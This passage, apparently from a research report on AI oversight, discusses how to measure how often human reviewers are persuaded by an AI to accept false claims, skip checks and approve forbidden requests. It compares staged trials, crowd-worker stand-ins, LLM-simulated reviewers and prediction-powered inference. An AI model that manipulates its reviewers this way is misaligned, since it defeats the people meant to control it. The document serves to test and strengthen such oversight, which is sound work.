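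The team can get more data on the later stages by starting some trials partway through. In trials that start at the second stage, a colleague who is in on the test vouches for the claim. In trials that start at the third, the colleague also says that the check is done. Suppose the team runs twenty trials of each kind.

| Stage | Reviewers who went on | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the false claim | 8 of 20 | 40% |
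| Skips the check | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Approves | 2 of 20 | 10% |

Multiplying the shares gives a failure rate of 0.8%. If that is correct, sixty ordinary trials would have a 62% chance of showing no failures, in which case the company would learn only that the rate is probably below 4.9%.

The stages give a useful estimate but are less helpful for the upper bound. A standard approximation puts the bound at 3.2%. A stricter method bounds each stage at 98.3% confidence and multiplies the results, giving 10%, which is worse than the bound from the sixty clean trials. The stages are more valuable for showing where to intervene. In this example, making the check compulsory would block the only route to approval the team has modelled.

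The larger danger is that one hidden trait, such as a general tendency to trust the AI, affects every stage. Suppose 10% of reviewers are trusting and have a 90% chance of continuing at each stage, while the other 90% have a 10% chance. If the team tests each stage on a fresh random sample, it will find that 18% of reviewers continue each time. Multiplying the rates for three stages gives 0.18³, or 0.58%.

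The true failure rate is 7.4%, nearly thirteen times as high. Out of 1,000 reviewers, 180 accept the claim, but 90 of those are the trusting kind, so half of the 180 skip the check, and 82% of those who skip it approve. The later rates are higher because the earlier stages filter out sceptical reviewers. Multiplying the overall rates for each stage ignores this, which is the same mistake as multiplying two committee members' failure rates when some attacks are stronger than others.

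Following the same people through every stage avoids the error but again leaves too few people at the last stage. As a compromise, the team could start the second stage only with reviewers who have actually accepted a false claim. It should also check whether people who fail at one stage tend to fail at the others.

### People who stand in for reviewers

A company with six reviewers can still recruit hundreds of other people to play the role. Akbulut et al. and Fan et al. both used crowd workers, who are cheap to hire and easy to find. Neither study compared crowd workers with people whose job is to approve requests.

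Crowd workers could fail more or less often than a company's reviewers. Crowd workers lose little by approving something harmful, and many want to finish quickly. Reviewers know the rules and may have to answer for a mistake, but they also have a backlog and a working relationship with the AI that they may not want to disrupt. Fan and colleagues also removed people who failed attention checks or exceeded the interaction limits, which left 274 of the 313 they recruited. A company can't remove inattentive reviewers from its results, because their approvals still take effect.

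A small trial on real reviewers gives little evidence about whether they fail as often as stand-ins. Suppose 600 stand-ins fail 5% of the time and the company's six reviewers refuse all thirty attacks. Reviewers who also failed 5% of the time would refuse all thirty about one time in five, so the company can't even conclude that its reviewers are better than the stand-ins.

Stand-ins are more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating the reviewers' failure rate. They can show which of fifty arguments is strongest, how much success rates vary between arguments and whether a scenario is confusing. The company can then use its few real trials on the strongest arguments. This works if arguments that persuade the public also tend to persuade reviewers, which is plausible but needs checking too.

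### Language models that play reviewers

A language model told to act as a reviewer is even cheaper, and can be tested on thousands of attacks overnight. But the evidence so far suggests that its answers may not resemble those of real people.

Simulated people are often persuaded when real people aren't. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to persuade about 1,200 Americans to behave in a more environmentally friendly way, mostly through conversations with a chatbot. They repeated the experiment with about 1,200 simulated participants based on those people's answers and 1,200 invented ones. The real people barely changed. Both simulated groups changed markedly, though the group based on real people came closer to the real result.

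*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated individuals with the real people they were based on. The study asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each person from their demographic details, personality scores and starting view. Five of the six showed no significant overall lean in either direction. But the average error for an individual was 0.64 to 0.90 steps on a five-step scale, and the simulated views changed more often than people's did, by smaller amounts. The models also produced too few extreme views in most cases. This is a serious weakness for estimating rare failures, which depend on the few people whose views move a long way.

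All six models failed to reproduce the final views when they also had to estimate the starting ones. A company would therefore need to know how suspicious each reviewer is before the attack, and could not infer this from a job title and personality test alone.

Simulations are no more reliable for choosing the strongest attack. Pohl and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04 to 0.02) between people's and models' rankings of how convincing comments were. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not, and they judged each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They scored 0.08 to 0.18 on Cohen's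 kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

The errors also depended on the model. Half of the replies had changed somebody's mind, but the published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 judged about 33% of all replies persuasive and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. A company could therefore get a much higher or lower failure rate by choosing a different simulator. Averaging several models would not solve this, because they agreed with each other considerably more than with people. Every model also became harder to persuade when told to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster.

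Moore and colleagues found a stranger failure, in which repetition alone persuaded simulated people. A simple program repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" in every message, with no argument. In one conversation, this moved a simulated person's belief from 3% to 92%, while a full set of arguments from GPT-5 left the belief at 3%. Across 27 topics, the program ranked first or second out of six persuaders against ordinary simulated people, ahead of several leading models.

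Moore and colleagues then built a simulator that keeps an explicit record of a person's related beliefs and updates them according to fixed rules. The repetitive program came last against this simulator. Another AI rated the simulator's conversations about as human-like as real ones, with 81 points against 80. But when they compared its predictions with the outcomes for real people, it was barely better than the ordinary simulators, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. They describe the comparison as a pilot.

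Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind object to simulated users in general. They argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their mind, so a test on simulated users is only as good as the simulation's resemblance to real use. The comparisons above support this argument, but those studies all measured opinions, and none gave the simulated person logs, rules and the power to refuse. Simulated reviewers might do better or worse in that setting. For now, a company can reasonably use them to find broken test scenarios before real reviewers see them, but it should not count simulated approvals in the failure rate.

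### Correcting simulations with a few real trials

There is a method for using predictions that may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of real measurements. For a failure rate, the company simulates a reviewer's decision on a large number of requests, N, and gives a random n of the same kind to real reviewers as well as to the simulator. The estimate is

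average simulated failure rate over the N requests − average of (simulated outcome − human outcome) over the n requests

The second part measures how far the simulator is off, and subtracting it removes the bias. A 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(variance of (simulated − human) / n + variance of simulated / N)

With a large N, the second term almost disappears. If the simulator also predicts individual human decisions well, the differences in the first term are small and the margin shrinks. The method doesn't require the simulator to be accurate, but an inaccurate one won't help much.

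Suppose the simulator approves 6% of 10,000 forbidden requests. Of the thirty requests that the real reviewers handled, it approves two (6.7%) and the reviewers approve none. The estimated failure rate is then 6% − 6.7%, or −0.7%, which is impossible. A simulator that approved forbidden requests far more often, passing 60% of the 10,000 and 18 of the thirty, would give an estimate of exactly 0%.

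The simulator's overall failure rate cancels out because the human outcomes are all zero. This leaves only the difference between its results on two samples, which mostly reflects luck in choosing the thirty requests. The margin of error describes only how much the simulator's decisions vary, so if the simulator never approved anything either, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, like the textbook interval for thirty refusals.

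*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that multiplies every simulated outcome by a number, λ. With a well-chosen λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human data alone. The best value depends on how strongly simulated failures correlate with human ones. If no human fails, the measured covariance is zero, so λ is set to zero and the simulations have no effect on the estimate. The company then has only its thirty refusals, which give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate.

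Even with some human failures, the gain depends on a good simulator. With many simulations and the best λ, n human trials are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human outcomes. If ρ is 0.7, thirty trials are worth 59. If it is 0.18, about the best agreement that Chen and colleagues found, they are worth 31.

The method is more useful if reviewers give scores from 0 to 100, because those vary even when everyone refuses. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the margin of error on the average score of 25 from about 5.4 points to 3.8. But the method would not show whether the normal or the heavier-tailed curve is right, and that choice changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of 27.
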